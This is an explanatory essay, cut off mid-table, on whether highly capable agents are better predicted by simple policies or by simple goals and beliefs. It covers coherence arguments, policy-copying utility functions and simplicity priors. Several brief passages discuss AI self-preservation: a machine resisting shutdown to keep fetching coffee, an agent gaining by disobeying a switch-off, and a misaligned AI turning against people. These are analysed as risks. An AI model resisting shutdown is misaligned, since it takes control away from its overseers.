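# Predicting highly capable agents: simple goals and beliefs or simple policies

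## Two ways to predict what an agent will do

In decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a company or a chess program. An agent is fairly easy to predict while its circumstances stay the same, because it will mostly do what it did before. In a new situation, the observer has to extrapolate from the agent's past behaviour. One way is to assume that the agent follows a simple rule of behaviour and will keep following it. Another is to assume that it has simple goals and beliefs, and to work out which action would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. Both assumptions can fit everything the agent has done so far and still lead to different predictions about what it will do next.

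For example, a commuter named Ruth has left her flat at half past seven every working day for two years, walked to the same station, taken the same line to the centre and reached her desk before nine. One evening she reads that the operator will close the line for repairs the next morning, and she has the whole evening to think about it.

An observer who assumes that she repeats her routine predicts that she will leave at half past seven, walk to the station and find the gate locked. The observer can't say much about what she will do next, because she hasn't met a locked gate in two years of mornings. Perhaps she will wait, or perhaps she will go home. An observer who assumes that she wants to reach work and knows the city predicts that she will leave early and catch the number 12 bus, from a stop where nobody has seen her wait. This prediction is more specific and could more easily be wrong.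 It also depends on what she believes. If she had missed the notice, she would walk to the station as usual, and both observers would expect her to.

An observer who predicts from goals can also be wrong, because the same behavior can fit more than one goal. Ruth's two years of arriving at work on time fit both "get the day's work done" and "be at the desk by nine." If she then phones her manager and works from home, an observer who inferred the first goal may have expected it, but one who inferred the second would not have.

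### The terms, in Ruth's case

A policy is a rule that specifies which action an agent takes after any history of observations. Ruth's policy covers an ordinary Tuesday, the morning after she reads the notice, and a morning when she has a broken ankle. The observer has seen only a small part of her behaviour and has to guess the rest. "On working days, walk to the station at half past seven and board the first train to the centre" is a short policy that fits what the observer has seen. Every agent has a policy, even one that deliberates carefully, because a policy describes what the agent does and leaves open how it decides. The substantive assumption is therefore that the policy is simple.

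A utility function formally represents an agent's goals by ranking outcomes or whole histories numerically. In the standard picture, which *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes and then disputes, the function assigns a real number to each world, meaning each complete way things could be. A coarse version is enough for Ruth's morning. Suppose that arriving by nine is worth 10 to her, arriving late is worth 6, and not arriving is worth 0, and that a taxi fare subtracts 3.

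Her world-model is her set of beliefs about how the world works and what follows from each action. Here it amounts to a few probabilities about buses, taxis and repair crews. The planner is the procedure that turns goals and a world-model into actions. The textbook planner multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given the action, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest sum, which is the action's expected utility:

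EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | history, action) × U(outcome)

With invented but plausible probabilities, Ruth's evening looks like this:

| Action | By nine | Late | Never | Fare | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the station | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Number 12 bus | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Taxi | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 6.8 |

So the planner returns the bus. Now suppose she hears that half the drivers are ill, and her probability of arriving by nine on the bus falls from 0.80 to 0.10, with 0.90 for arriving late. The bus's score drops to 6.4, and the planner returns the taxi. The predicted action has changed because one of her beliefs changed, while her goals stayed the same. An observer who knows only her routine has no comparable way to use the news about the drivers.

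A prior is a probability distribution that an observer holds before looking at the evidence. Observers need one because evidence alone never rules out all hypotheses but one. Harman (1988) gives the example of a function whose known values include F(4) = 8 and F(9) = 18. Most people would guess F(X) = 2X. But F(X) = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9) fits the known values just as well, as do infinitely many other formulas. At X = 5, which is not among the known values, the first formula gives 10 and the second gives −22. Harman accepts the natural reason for preferring the first formula, which is that it is simpler and less ad hoc. He then asks what makes one hypothesis simpler than another and why anyone should take simplicity as an indication of truth. Both questions also apply to hypotheses about Ruth.

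A standard measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits in the shortest description of something in a chosen language. A simplicity prior gives less probability to hypotheses that take more bits to describe. In the usual version, each extra bit halves the probability, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less probable.

How simple a description is depends partly on the language it is written in. *On the role of simplicity in science* observes that the notions of simplicity precise enough to define depend strongly on the language of the theory. It disputes the well-known argument that this dependence is fatal because every theory is trivially simple in some suitably chosen language. According to the paper, that argument fails for realistic theories if the new language has to preserve their empirical content. Some dependence still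 remains. The description of Ruth's routine is very short in a language with a single word for it, and long in one that has to spell out clocks and pavements. A language with short words for wanting and believing favours the description in terms of goals. At the least, an observer should write both descriptions of her in the same language before counting bits.

The two assumptions can now be stated as priors. A policy prior is a probability distribution over behaviour that favours policies with short descriptions. A goal-belief prior is a probability distribution over behaviour that favours short descriptions of goals and world-model, with a planner deriving the actions. The two are comparable because both assign probabilities to what Ruth might do. An observer who describes her policy as a list of habits needs an extra clause, "but take the number 12 when the line is closed", which adds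 bits and has no support in the record. An observer who describes her goals and beliefs can derive the bus trip from her wanting to be at work and knowing the bus map. Describing the map also takes many bits, so whether this description is shorter overall depends on how many other predictions the same map supports.

### When the two descriptions come apart

A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike those in which the agent was trained or observed. The closed line is out of distribution for anyone who has watched Ruth only on ordinary mornings.

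*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives a cleaner example, because we can see how both agents work. Two programs play tic-tac-toe. One reads the board and the rules and chooses its move by minimax, which searches the possible continuations assuming the opponent plays as well as possible. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. Both make the same moves, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching ordinary games, however many they saw. Then someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The minimax program still plays optimally, but the table program keeps making the moves that suited the old rules and loses to almost any opponent.

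The result depends on the minimax program being given the new rules. Without them, both the program and the table would play the old game, much as Ruth would walk to the station if she had missed the notice. A goal-belief description therefore has an advantage in new situations only when the agent learns of the change and can work out what follows from it.

According to the same essay, when people say an agent has a goal, they mean to predict how it will behave in new situations. The essay's example from AI is the worry that a machine will resist being switched off because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. The worry is about a situation the machine has not yet faced. Such predictions are empty if "follow this particular policy" or "pick actions that begin with the letter A" can count as a goal. The essay excludes both but admits that it has no theoretical account of where to draw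 the line. A simplicity prior is one possible way to draw it.

### The 2021 claim

That candidate came up in a 2021 online discussion among people concerned with AI risk. The discussion began with an essay about Dutch books. A Dutch book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Similar arguments about preferences describe an agent who pays to make a series of trades and ends up with what it had at the start, minus the money it paid. People often conclude that capable agents will avoid such losses and so will be coherent, meaning that they choose as if maximising one fixed expected utility.

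The essay doubted that circular preferences are always a fault. It gave the example of a person who eats an excellent meal and then happily pays to be hungry again, so as to enjoy another. The diner sees this as buying a welcome service, although on paper it is a money pump. The essay tentatively concluded that utility functions may be a poor abstraction for agents in general, including highly capable ones.

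One commenter went further and objected that if utility is assigned to whole histories instead of momentary states, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Saying that an agent maximises a utility function would then not rule out any behaviour, so an observer might as well drop utilities and think directly about policies.

Another participant accepted that utility theory by itself permits any policy, but argued that it yields predictions if an observer also assumes simplicity. Assuming that an agent's beliefs and utility function are simple gives a very different distribution over actions from assuming that its policy is simple. This participant expected simple goals with simple world-models to generalise better than simple policies for people in unusual situations who have time to think. On this reading, utility theory is an empirical claim that highly capable agents will tend to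 behave in ways that simple utility functions can explain, and having a simple policy would not be enough to meet that description.

The participant offered only indirect support for the part of the simplicity assumption that concerns humans. People describe one another in terms of goals and beliefs as well as habits and norms, and they would probably not bother if habits and norms alone predicted behavior well enough. This is suggestive, but people also talk about reasons to excuse, blame and persuade, and they might keep doing so even if it helped little with prediction. The participant had no settled argument for the part about highly capable agents. The usual coherence arguments do not supply one because they do not mention simplicity, and the participant left open whether someone could rebuild them with premises that do. The participant was more confident that the simplicity assumption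 captures what the two sides disagreed about.

The claim's proponent also thought that simple policies often describe realistic agents better, and suggested combining the two priors. The main critic in the exchange agreed with the prediction about people, but thought it came from everyday psychology rather than utility theory.

### The observer's prior and the agent's insides

An observer can predict Ruth well by assuming she has goals, even if she has no list of goals in her head that she consults. The observer can choose between priors by checking which one forecasts her actions more accurately, but that accuracy alone doesn't show what mechanism inside her produces them.

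Expected utility theory in its standard form specifies which acts to choose, given the agent's beliefs and desires, but not the process that leads to the choice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a person out for a walk. The walker does not have to consider all the options at every step, picture all their outcomes and compute the sums. Nobody could do that, although some authors take the theory to require it. Similarly, Ruth may catch the bus just because she pictured the locked gate and disliked it, without ever having done the arithmetic in the table above.

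Other writers do make a claim about how the agent works inside. *agi will have learnt utility functions* describes the old idea of an agent with one fixed utility function and an optimisation process wrapped around it. The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a learning agent. In such an agent the planner and the utility function are separate parts, and any planner works with any utility function if their inputs and outputs match. An engineer could therefore change the agent's goals without changing its competence. Finding out whether a brain or a trained network has separate parts like these requires looking inside it or intervening on it, because accurate forecasts of its behaviour are not enough to establish this.

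An observer can predict an agent well by assuming it has goals even when it has none, and can predict an agent that does have goals without considering them. Under the ordinary rules of tic-tac-toe, assuming that the lookup table wants to win predicts its moves well and takes far fewer bits than the table itself, although nothing inside the table searches for a win. Ruth presumably does want things, but she is so regular on ordinary mornings that her routine is enough to predict what she will do. What is inside the agent starts to matter for prediction when the situation changes, which is why reversing the rules reveals that the table isn't searching for a win.

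*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* warns that a description of an agent's goals may predict its behaviour in new situations with high precision, or may only be the best guess of someone who knows little about the agent. The essay illustrates the second case with OpenAI Five, a game-playing program. Someone who knows that it learned by playing against itself can predict that it has never met certain tricks, such as an opponent who stands still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. Knowing only that it is trying to win is not enough to predict this. The essay also discusses the argument that a very intelligent AI system with slightly wrong goals will turn against people. If the goals in that argument are only a best guess made with little knowledge of the system, the essay argues, nobody should extrapolate from them to extreme scenarios with much confidence.

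Looking inside an agent would not settle the choice of prior either. An investigator might find a planner and a stored utility function, but if that function contained thousands of special cases, the goal-belief prior would have given the agent very little probability. Or the investigator might find no stored goal at all. According to the essay on goal-directed behaviour, many people are goal-directed even though their brains contain no built-in goal that they use to choose actions.

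Read strictly, the 2021 claim is about behaviour, so finding no utility function inside a capable agent would not refute it. Capable agents that kept going to the locked gate after reading the notice would count against it.

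## Why utility theory predicts nothing without a simplicity assumption

People who expect capable agents to maximise expected utility usually rely on the coherence argument. They argue that an agent whose preferences violate certain axioms is open to a sure loss, and that capable agents avoid sure losses. They conclude that capable agents satisfy the axioms and therefore act as expected utility maximisers.

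The best-known axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They apply to preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
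- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the probability goes to the same third lottery.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

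### Paying to go nowhere

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, supports the first premise with the example of a traveller whose preferences violate transitivity. She prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and she will pay $50 for a taxi to a city she prefers to the one she is in. If she starts in Berkeley, she takes three taxis and ends up back there with $150 less than if she had stayed, and her preferences would lead her to make the same trip again.

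The same article gives a subtler argument for independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Suppose two ten-sided dice settle the second pair of gambles, and neither gamble pays out unless the first die shows a 9. Someone with these preferences pays a penny to switch from the $1 million gamble to the $5 million gamble. If the first die then shows a 9, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the person pays another penny to switch back.

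The second premise can hold even if the agent has never heard of the axioms, as long as something reacts to the missing $150. The agent might notice the waste and change its ways, its programmers might fix it, or a training process might reward versions that keep their money. Perfect coherence would take more computation than any real agent has, so Arbital concludes only that the agent will look coherent to people. They won't be able to predict any large violation in advance, because the agent can find and remove any violation that they can find with little computation. Arbital allows that a violation might survive if the agent loses nothing by it, or if the system became powerful by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware and never had the chance to modify itself.

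### A utility function for any policy

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that the conclusion is empty even if both premises are true, because every policy maximises some utility function over histories. The construction is short. Take any policy π that picks one action after each history, and let an agent act for T steps. Award one point for each step at which its action matches the one π prescribes:

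U(history) = Σ (from t = 1 to T) [action at step t = π(history before step t)]

The bracket equals 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they don't. This is the policy-copying utility function for π.

To see that π maximises utility after every history, suppose the agent has taken t steps and scored k points, perhaps after departing from π several times. With T − t steps left, its total can't exceed k + T − t. Following π from here reaches that total whatever the environment does, while each departure loses a point that no later action can recover. So π is the only optimal way to continue, whatever probabilities the agent assigns to what happens next.

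Now take a robot that twitches left or right each second, following a list made by tossing a coin. For four seconds the list reads left, right, right, left. Suppose a fault makes the robot twitch left instead of right at the second step, so that it has one point after two steps.

| Third and fourth twitches | Final score |
|---|---|
| Right, left (the list) | 3 |
| Right, right | 2 |
| Left, left | 2 |
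| Left, right | 1 |

The robot's best option is to return to the list. It therefore maximises expected utility perfectly, and no trader can exploit it, because it would gain nothing from any trade that interrupted its twitching.

The construction needs an adjustment if an action can end the run early. An agent copying a policy that switches it off might score higher by disobeying once, staying on, and collecting points for many more steps. Awarding the points for all the remaining steps when the agent switches off removes this incentive.

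Both predictions about Ruth and her closed railway line are therefore compatible with utility theory. She maximises utility by catching the number 12 bus if her utility function assigns value to reaching work, and by standing at the locked gate if it assigns a point to every working morning she walks to the station at half past seven.

The trick depends on treating whole histories, including the agent's own actions, as the outcomes. If utility depended only on the state of the world at a moment, the traveller's round trip would look irrational again, because she ends where she started but with less money. But many ordinary goals aren't about momentary states. A pianist who wants to play a piece from beginning to end won't be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely believing that she played the rest. If utility can depend on histories, as the pianist's goal requires, then the traveller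 may just like round trips. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be over states.

The theorem still rules out some preferences when outcomes are entire histories, because an agent's preferences between gambles on those histories could violate independence. But an observer of the agent's behaviour never sees those preferences. If someone asks the agent to choose between two such gambles, the question and the answer become part of the one history that occurs, and a policy-copying function can award a point for the answer.

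Shah argues that restricting the argument to intelligent agents doesn't rule out the twitching robot, because the robot could contain an excellent model of the world and never use it to choose a twitch. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but this is a fact about builders that the axioms don't imply.

### Whether violators must lose

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first premise instead. Writers on AI risk often say that theorems have established it, and Thornley examined the theorems they cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms with expected utility but does not concern losses. Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, which are policies for which some alternative does better in at least one circumstance and never does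 worse, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. On Thornley's reading, none of these theorems shows that an agent who violates the axioms must choose a dominated option.

One reply is that money pumps can replace the simplicity assumption, since philosophers have built them for all four axioms. Thornley thinks that the completeness pump fails, and that the most careful pumps for the other three rely on completeness.

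Completeness excludes what he calls preferential gaps. A woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has a gap. She can pick one of the two arbitrarily without being indifferent between them, so the fact that an agent always has to choose something doesn't make its preferences complete.

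In the money pump for completeness, she can first take the egg with a dollar. She may turn it down, since she doesn't prefer it to the album, which she can have at the next step. There she chooses between the album and the egg alone, and she may take the egg, since she doesn't prefer the album to it. She then has the egg when she could have had the egg and a dollar. But her preferences don't force her to make that second choice. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. He argues that this rule protects her from every such pump and never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from the last one.

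Thornley and Shah use "expected utility maximiser" in different senses. In the strict sense, the woman isn't a maximiser, because no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars represents her preferences. Thornley's point is that she can avoid losses without becoming one, so the coherence argument doesn't establish the strict conclusion. In the loose sense, she is a maximiser whether or not the coherence argument works, because every policy, including hers with its rule, maximises its own policy-copying function.

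### Coherence as an incentive

A weaker version of the argument might survive. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a coherent agent could behave in any way, but replies that an observer should care about which behaviour is probable. She takes coherence arguments to describe an incentive. Incoherent agents and their makers both have a reason to make the agents coherent, and coherent competitors may do better.

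In her view, the incentive depends on what happens inside the agent. Suppose an assistant program signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for a membership without mornings. Under a policy-copying function, this sequence maximizes utility, as any other would. But if the program's actual motives are to get its owner a good membership and to save money, and it weighs them differently from one choice to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice the waste and change, it has a reason to do so.

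Grace guesses that when an agent reforms its preferences, it usually ends up close to where it started and less conflicted. An agent that values a red ball at anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to end up wanting one particular sequence of red and blue purchases for its own sake. Grace doesn't know how strong the incentive to become coherent is, and observes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. An agent with nothing like preferences may not have this incentive.

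In the discussion under Grace's essay, Shah agreed that the argument works for an agent that already cares about things, if the observer's prior is that those things are simple, but he thought this assumed goal-directedness from the start. He and Grace came to agree that coherence might take an agent from weak goals to strong ones, and that getting from intelligence to having any goals needs a separate argument. Richard Ngo, who also took part, thought nobody had explained what preferences inside a real agent are, apart from patterns in its behaviour. He compared expected utility to a computer game character's health points, which obey clear rules in the game but are a poor guide to designing an artificial liver.

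*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* likewise grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses a connection between the axioms and goals. Grace's guess about the coloured balls suggests that this connection might be simplicity. She expects twelve blue balls to one red rather than a peculiar sequence of purchases. Both are coherent, but the first is much simpler to state.

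### The price of a random action

An observer can make a preference for simple utility functions explicit by using a prior. Arbital's *Random utility function* applies the usual simplicity prior, which gives each utility function U a weight of 2^(−K(U)), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies U. Every policy is still possible, but the weights differ enormously.

Ngo remarks in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that if a sizeable share of an agent's actions are random, only an extremely complex utility function can describe it as a maximiser, because a random action will eventually falsify any simple one. Over 1,000 seconds, the twitching robot has 2^1000 possible sequences of twitches, or about 10^301. Suppose an observer wants goals and beliefs under which the robot's actual sequence is the only optimal one. A planner could compute the sequence from those goals and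 beliefs, so they must contain all the information in it. Fewer than 2^990 programs are shorter than 990 bits, so they can single out fewer than one sequence in a thousand. Almost every sequence therefore needs about 1,000 bits of goals and beliefs, apart from a fixed allowance for the planner. The policy-copying function also needs about 1,000 bits, because it has to include the list of twitches.

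A shorter utility function doesn't make the robot's actual sequence of twitches more probable. If the observer supposes that the robot is indifferent to everything, the function takes almost no bits, but every twitch is then optimal and the planner has to break each tie at random. The sequence still has probability 2^(−1000), the same as under the short policy "toss a coin every second". So a robot like this gives no reason to prefer either prior over the other. Calling it a maximiser is harmless, but it doesn't shorten the description of the robot's behaviour or help predict the next twitch.

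A simple utility function can shorten the description of an agent's actions when the agent is only partly random. Suppose an agent chooses the better of two actions except on a random tenth of occasions, when it tosses a coin. It will take the worse action about 5% of the time. An observer who knows its goals and beliefs and allows for that error rate needs about 0.29 bits per action, or about 290 bits for 1,000 actions. Listing the actions takes 1,000 bits. The description in terms of goals is therefore shorter if the goals, beliefs and planner take up less than about 700 bits, and the saving grows with the number of actions. This description also predicts the next action, and that prediction could be wrong.

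Even so, a preference for simple utility functions doesn't exclude every odd agent. An agent that always picks the action whose name comes first alphabetically has a very short policy. Its policy-copying function is only a little longer, because it just adds an instruction to count the actions that match the policy. So if utility functions can score the agent's own actions, any simple policy has a fairly simple utility function, and a formal comparison of the two priors has to account for this.

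### Rebuilding the argument with simplicity in it

The coherence argument by itself gives no reason to expect simple goals. A traveller could assign an arbitrary dollar value to each of ten thousand towns and stick to those values in every trade. Her utility function would fill many pages, but she would never lose money to a money pump, because money pumps exploit conflicts between preferences and hers are consistent.

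One way to add the missing premise is to restrict what counts as a different outcome. Training processes, markets and natural selection don't favour any one of the 2^1000 sequences of twitches a robot could make. If all the histories that these processes treat alike count as one outcome, every utility function has to give them the same value, which rules out the policy-copying function for the robot's list. Critics answer that the predictive content then comes from empirical facts about what these processes select for, and that coherence adds little. That seems right, but it matters less to an observer who only wants to predict agents and is free to use those facts. The restriction still permits the traveller's ten thousand prices if somebody cares about the differences between towns.

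Limits on memory support the policy prior at least as much as the goal-belief prior, because they favour short programs in general. A table with an arbitrary entry for every possible history would be larger than the physical universe, so any agent that exists must have a more compact program. A coin-tossing robot and a simple reflex also meet this requirement.

To be useful, a rebuilt argument would also have to restrict goals to ones about the world as the agent understands it. One can probably write a fairly concise function of a trained neural network's weights and activations whose minimisation reproduces everything the network computes. That function would have the form of a utility function, and might even compress the network's behaviour, but it would not reveal anything the network was trying to bring about.

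The two tic-tac-toe programs suggest how such an argument might go. Under fixed rules the lookup table never makes a losing move, so pressure against losses gives no reason to replace it with a program that searches. If the rules keep changing, the table needs new entries for each version, while the searching program needs only the new rules. The argument would have to show that capable agents face enough variety of this kind to make goals and a world-model the shorter description of successful behaviour. It would also have to show that the processes that produce these agents tend to find the shorter program, even when a longer one might avoid the same losses.

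## The two priors written out and compared

Writing the two priors as formulas makes it possible to check how far apart they are. Let π be a policy, U a utility function, and b an agent's beliefs, which give a probability to each possible next observation after any history and action. As before, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program for x. The policy prior gives each policy the weight

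W_P(π) = 2^(−K(π))

The goal-belief prior adds up the weights of all the pairs of goals and beliefs from which the planner derives that policy:

W_G(π) = Σ 2^(−K(U, b)), summed over every pair (U, b) with plan(U, b) = π

In both cases, dividing by the total over all policies turns the weights into probabilities. The second formula has a sum because agents with different goals can act alike, and every pair that leads to a policy adds to its weight. The planner is the same for every pair, so its length doesn't appear in the formula.

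### How K depends on the language

K is the Kolmogorov complexity. The version used here needs a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. Tossing a coin for each bit of a program in such a language produces a particular n-bit program with probability 2^(−n), so the weights can't add up to more than one.

The value of K depends on the programming language. A program written in one language will run in another if an interpreter is placed before it, so switching languages changes K by at most the length of an interpreter. That length is fixed for any two languages, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the string "0" encodes their favourite explanation and every rival explanation needs an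 extremely long string.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any prior can be presented as a preference for simplicity, by designing a code that gives the shortest codewords to whatever the prior already favours. They propose measuring length relative to the information the observer already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but an observer with internet access needs only a short command to download it, and one who has memorised the play needs only the words "text of Hamlet". They prove that a universal predictor with access to all this background can do substantially worse than another predictor only if the other's code contains extra information about the data.

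On this measure, an observer who owns a bus map needs only a few bits to describe what Ruth knows about buses. If the observer can also plan a journey, descriptions in terms of goals are short because they can refer to the observer's planner. But this also shortens the descriptions of some policies, because their programs can use the same map and planner.

### Why the priors agree up to a constant factor

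Suppose an agent acts for a fixed number of steps, with finite lists of possible actions and observations. Every program gets these lists and the number of steps as input that doesn't count toward its length. Utilities and probabilities are fractions, so a program can state them exactly. If actions tie, the planner takes the one listed first. Running time doesn't matter.

**From goals and beliefs to a policy.** The planner starts at the last step, works out which action has the highest expected utility after each history, and then moves back one step at a time. It is a program of some fixed length. Put it in front of the shortest program for a pair (U, b), and the result is a program for the policy that the pair leads to. So

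K(π) ≤ K(U, b) + c₁

where c₁ is roughly the length of the planner. No single pair can therefore have more than 2^(c₁) times the weight of its policy.

This doesn't yet bound the sum, because infinitely many pairs can lead to the same policy and their small weights might add up to a large one. Leonid Levin's coding theorem rules this out. A computer can run all programs in parallel and keep a running total of the weight it has found for each policy. Whenever a policy's total passes another power of two, the computer gives that policy a codeword of matching length. There are always enough codewords, because the totals for all policies add up to at most one. A policy with a total weight of 2^(−20) gets a codeword of about 20 bits, and the codeword together with the search procedure is a program for the policy. The sum is therefore at most 2^(c₁) × 2^(−K(π)), if c₁ is large enough to also cover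 the search procedure.

**From a policy to goals and beliefs.** Adding a few fixed lines to the shortest program for π turns it into the policy-copying utility function for π. We can pair this utility function with very simple beliefs, such as that all observations are always equally likely. The planner will return π, as it would under any other beliefs. So at least one pair leading to π has length at most K(π) + c₂, where c₂ is the combined length of the added lines and the simple beliefs.

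Putting the two steps together gives

2^(−c₂) × W_P(π) ≤ W_G(π) ≤ 2^(c₁) × W_P(π)

Turning the weights into probabilities can widen the gap by at most another constant factor. The same constants work for every policy, however long the agent acts and however many actions it has. If they could depend on the number of steps, the result would be trivial, because there are only finitely many policies for a given number of steps, and any two priors that give all of them some weight agree up to some factor.

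Armstrong and Mindermann proved a closely related result in which the planner can also vary. If a language can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward function, then no combination of planner and reward function is much simpler than the policy it produces, and the combinations that merely copy a policy are among the simplest that produce it.

A constant factor limits how much an observer can lose by choosing the wrong prior. Forecasters often score a prediction by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability they gave to what happened. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that if a forecaster averages over several experts and gives one of them weight w, the forecaster's total loss exceeds that expert's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. The same reasoning applies to the two priors. If the constants come to 60 bits, the observer with the worse prior loses at most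 60 bits more than the other, even after watching the agent for a million steps. An observer would have the same extra loss after making 60 fifty-fifty guesses about things the other observer correctly predicted with certainty.

The limit doesn't restrict when the loss occurs, though. All 60 bits of loss could occur on the first morning that Ruth's line is closed, so the two observers can agree for years and then make opposite predictions about the case they most wanted to predict.

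If any short program counts as a simple policy, then "run this planner with this goal and this map" is one, and the policy prior already gives it a good deal of weight. The 2021 claim that simple goals and beliefs generalise better than simple policies must therefore depend on the size of the constants, or on a narrower definition of a policy, such as a list of habits.

### What separates them in practice

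The constants matter most when the observer has little data. Listing 20 binary choices takes only 20 bits, so a 60-bit planner can't shorten the description of such a short record, even if it predicts every choice. More data would eventually make up for a bad choice of language, but nobody can say in advance how much data that would take. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result that even universal priors, which give some weight to every computable hypothesis, can be chosen to assign any probabilities to sequences of a given finite length.

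Running time can also make the two priors differ. If a planner looks 30 steps ahead, with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4^30 complete histories, or more than 10^18. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need over 36 years. The first step of the derivation builds a short program, but that program may therefore be too slow for an agent that has to act today.

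Whether the two priors diverge depends on which descriptions the observer penalises for being slow. One standard penalty adds the logarithm of the running time, about 60 bits for this planner, to the length of the program. Armstrong and Mindermann found that penalties of this kind don't remove the problem, since a planner can recognise a policy-copying function from its code and run the policy inside it. The other half of the derivation also holds, at least for each pair considered separately, if the observer penalises the pair for the time its planner takes. The priors diverge if the observer penalises slow policies but not slow planning. Ignoring planning time may be reasonable for Ruth, who has a whole evening to plan one journey, but it seems much less reasonable for a driver who has half a second to brake.

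Limits on memory, by contrast, rule out long tables of special cases but allow planning, because a planner can explore one branch at a time and store very little. An agent with little memory and plenty of time is therefore a better candidate for the goal-belief prior than one with a large memory and little time.

Observers can also separate the priors by requiring utility to depend only on outcomes, not on the agent's own actions. This excludes the policy-copying function that the second step of the derivation relied on. But odd beliefs can produce the same behavior as odd goals. Suppose Ruth cares only about keeping her job, and believes she will lose it if she ever fails to walk to the station at half past seven in the morning. She will walk there even though the gate is locked, and because she never skips the walk, she never finds out that her belief is wrong.

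Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a general version of this for AIXI, the idealised learning agent whose beliefs cover every computable environment. For any computable policy, they construct starting beliefs, which they call a dogmatic prior, under which AIXI expects zero reward forever if it departs from the policy. The environment that would punish a departure looks just like an ordinary one as long as AIXI complies, so nothing AIXI observes makes it less probable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that good exploration can ease the problem, because an agent that sometimes tries another action can discover that the punishment doesn't follow.

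A description of such a belief is only slightly longer than a description of the policy it enforces. If observers want the goal-belief prior to differ from the policy prior by more than a fixed number of bits, they have to restrict beliefs as well, for example to those that roughly fit what the agent could have learned about its surroundings.

With both restrictions in place, the first step of the derivation still holds, so an observer with the policy prior never loses more than about c₁ bits to one with the restricted goal-belief prior. The same bound doesn't hold in the other direction. A robot that patrols the same loop whatever lies in its path has a very short policy, but there may be no goal about outcomes that, combined with sensible beliefs, leads to exactly that loop. An observer with the restricted prior may therefore keep being surprised by the robot indefinitely. When an agent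 is pursuing an outcome, this observer makes sharper predictions from the start, because the restricted prior gives no probability to policies that don't pursue one.

### A worked example with mazes

An agent runs through a series of mazes, each with 12 junctions where it can turn left or right. There is a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner of every maze. The agent and the observer can both see the layout. The observer wants the shortest description of the agent's choices, and considers three candidates, with invented but convenient costs:

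- A route table lists every turn. It costs 12 bits for each maze.
- A description by goals consists of "get the cheese", instructions for reading a layout as a map, and a planner. It costs 60 bits once, and the turns in every maze then follow from it.
- A rule, "head for the top right", costs 10 bits once.

*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) gives the usual way to compare such candidates. The total message length is the length of the hypothesis plus −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the data. If a hypothesis predicts every turn correctly and with certainty, the second term is zero and the total is just the length of the hypothesis.

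After one maze the table takes 12 bits and the description by goals takes 60. They are the same length after five mazes, since 5 × 12 = 60, and with more mazes the description by goals is shorter. If the agent always takes the turn that points towards the corner, the corner rule is shorter than both, and it stays 50 bits shorter than the description by goals however many mazes the observer watches.

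Suppose some mazes contain dead ends, so the way to the cheese sometimes first leads away from the corner. The agent takes these detours, so the rule is wrong at 10 per cent of junctions. Each wrong prediction adds −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits, and each right one adds −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The average is 0.469 bits a junction, or about 5.6 bits a maze.

| Mazes seen | Route table | Goal, map and planner | Corner rule, always right | Corner rule, 10% errors |
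|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 60 | 10 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 38.1 |
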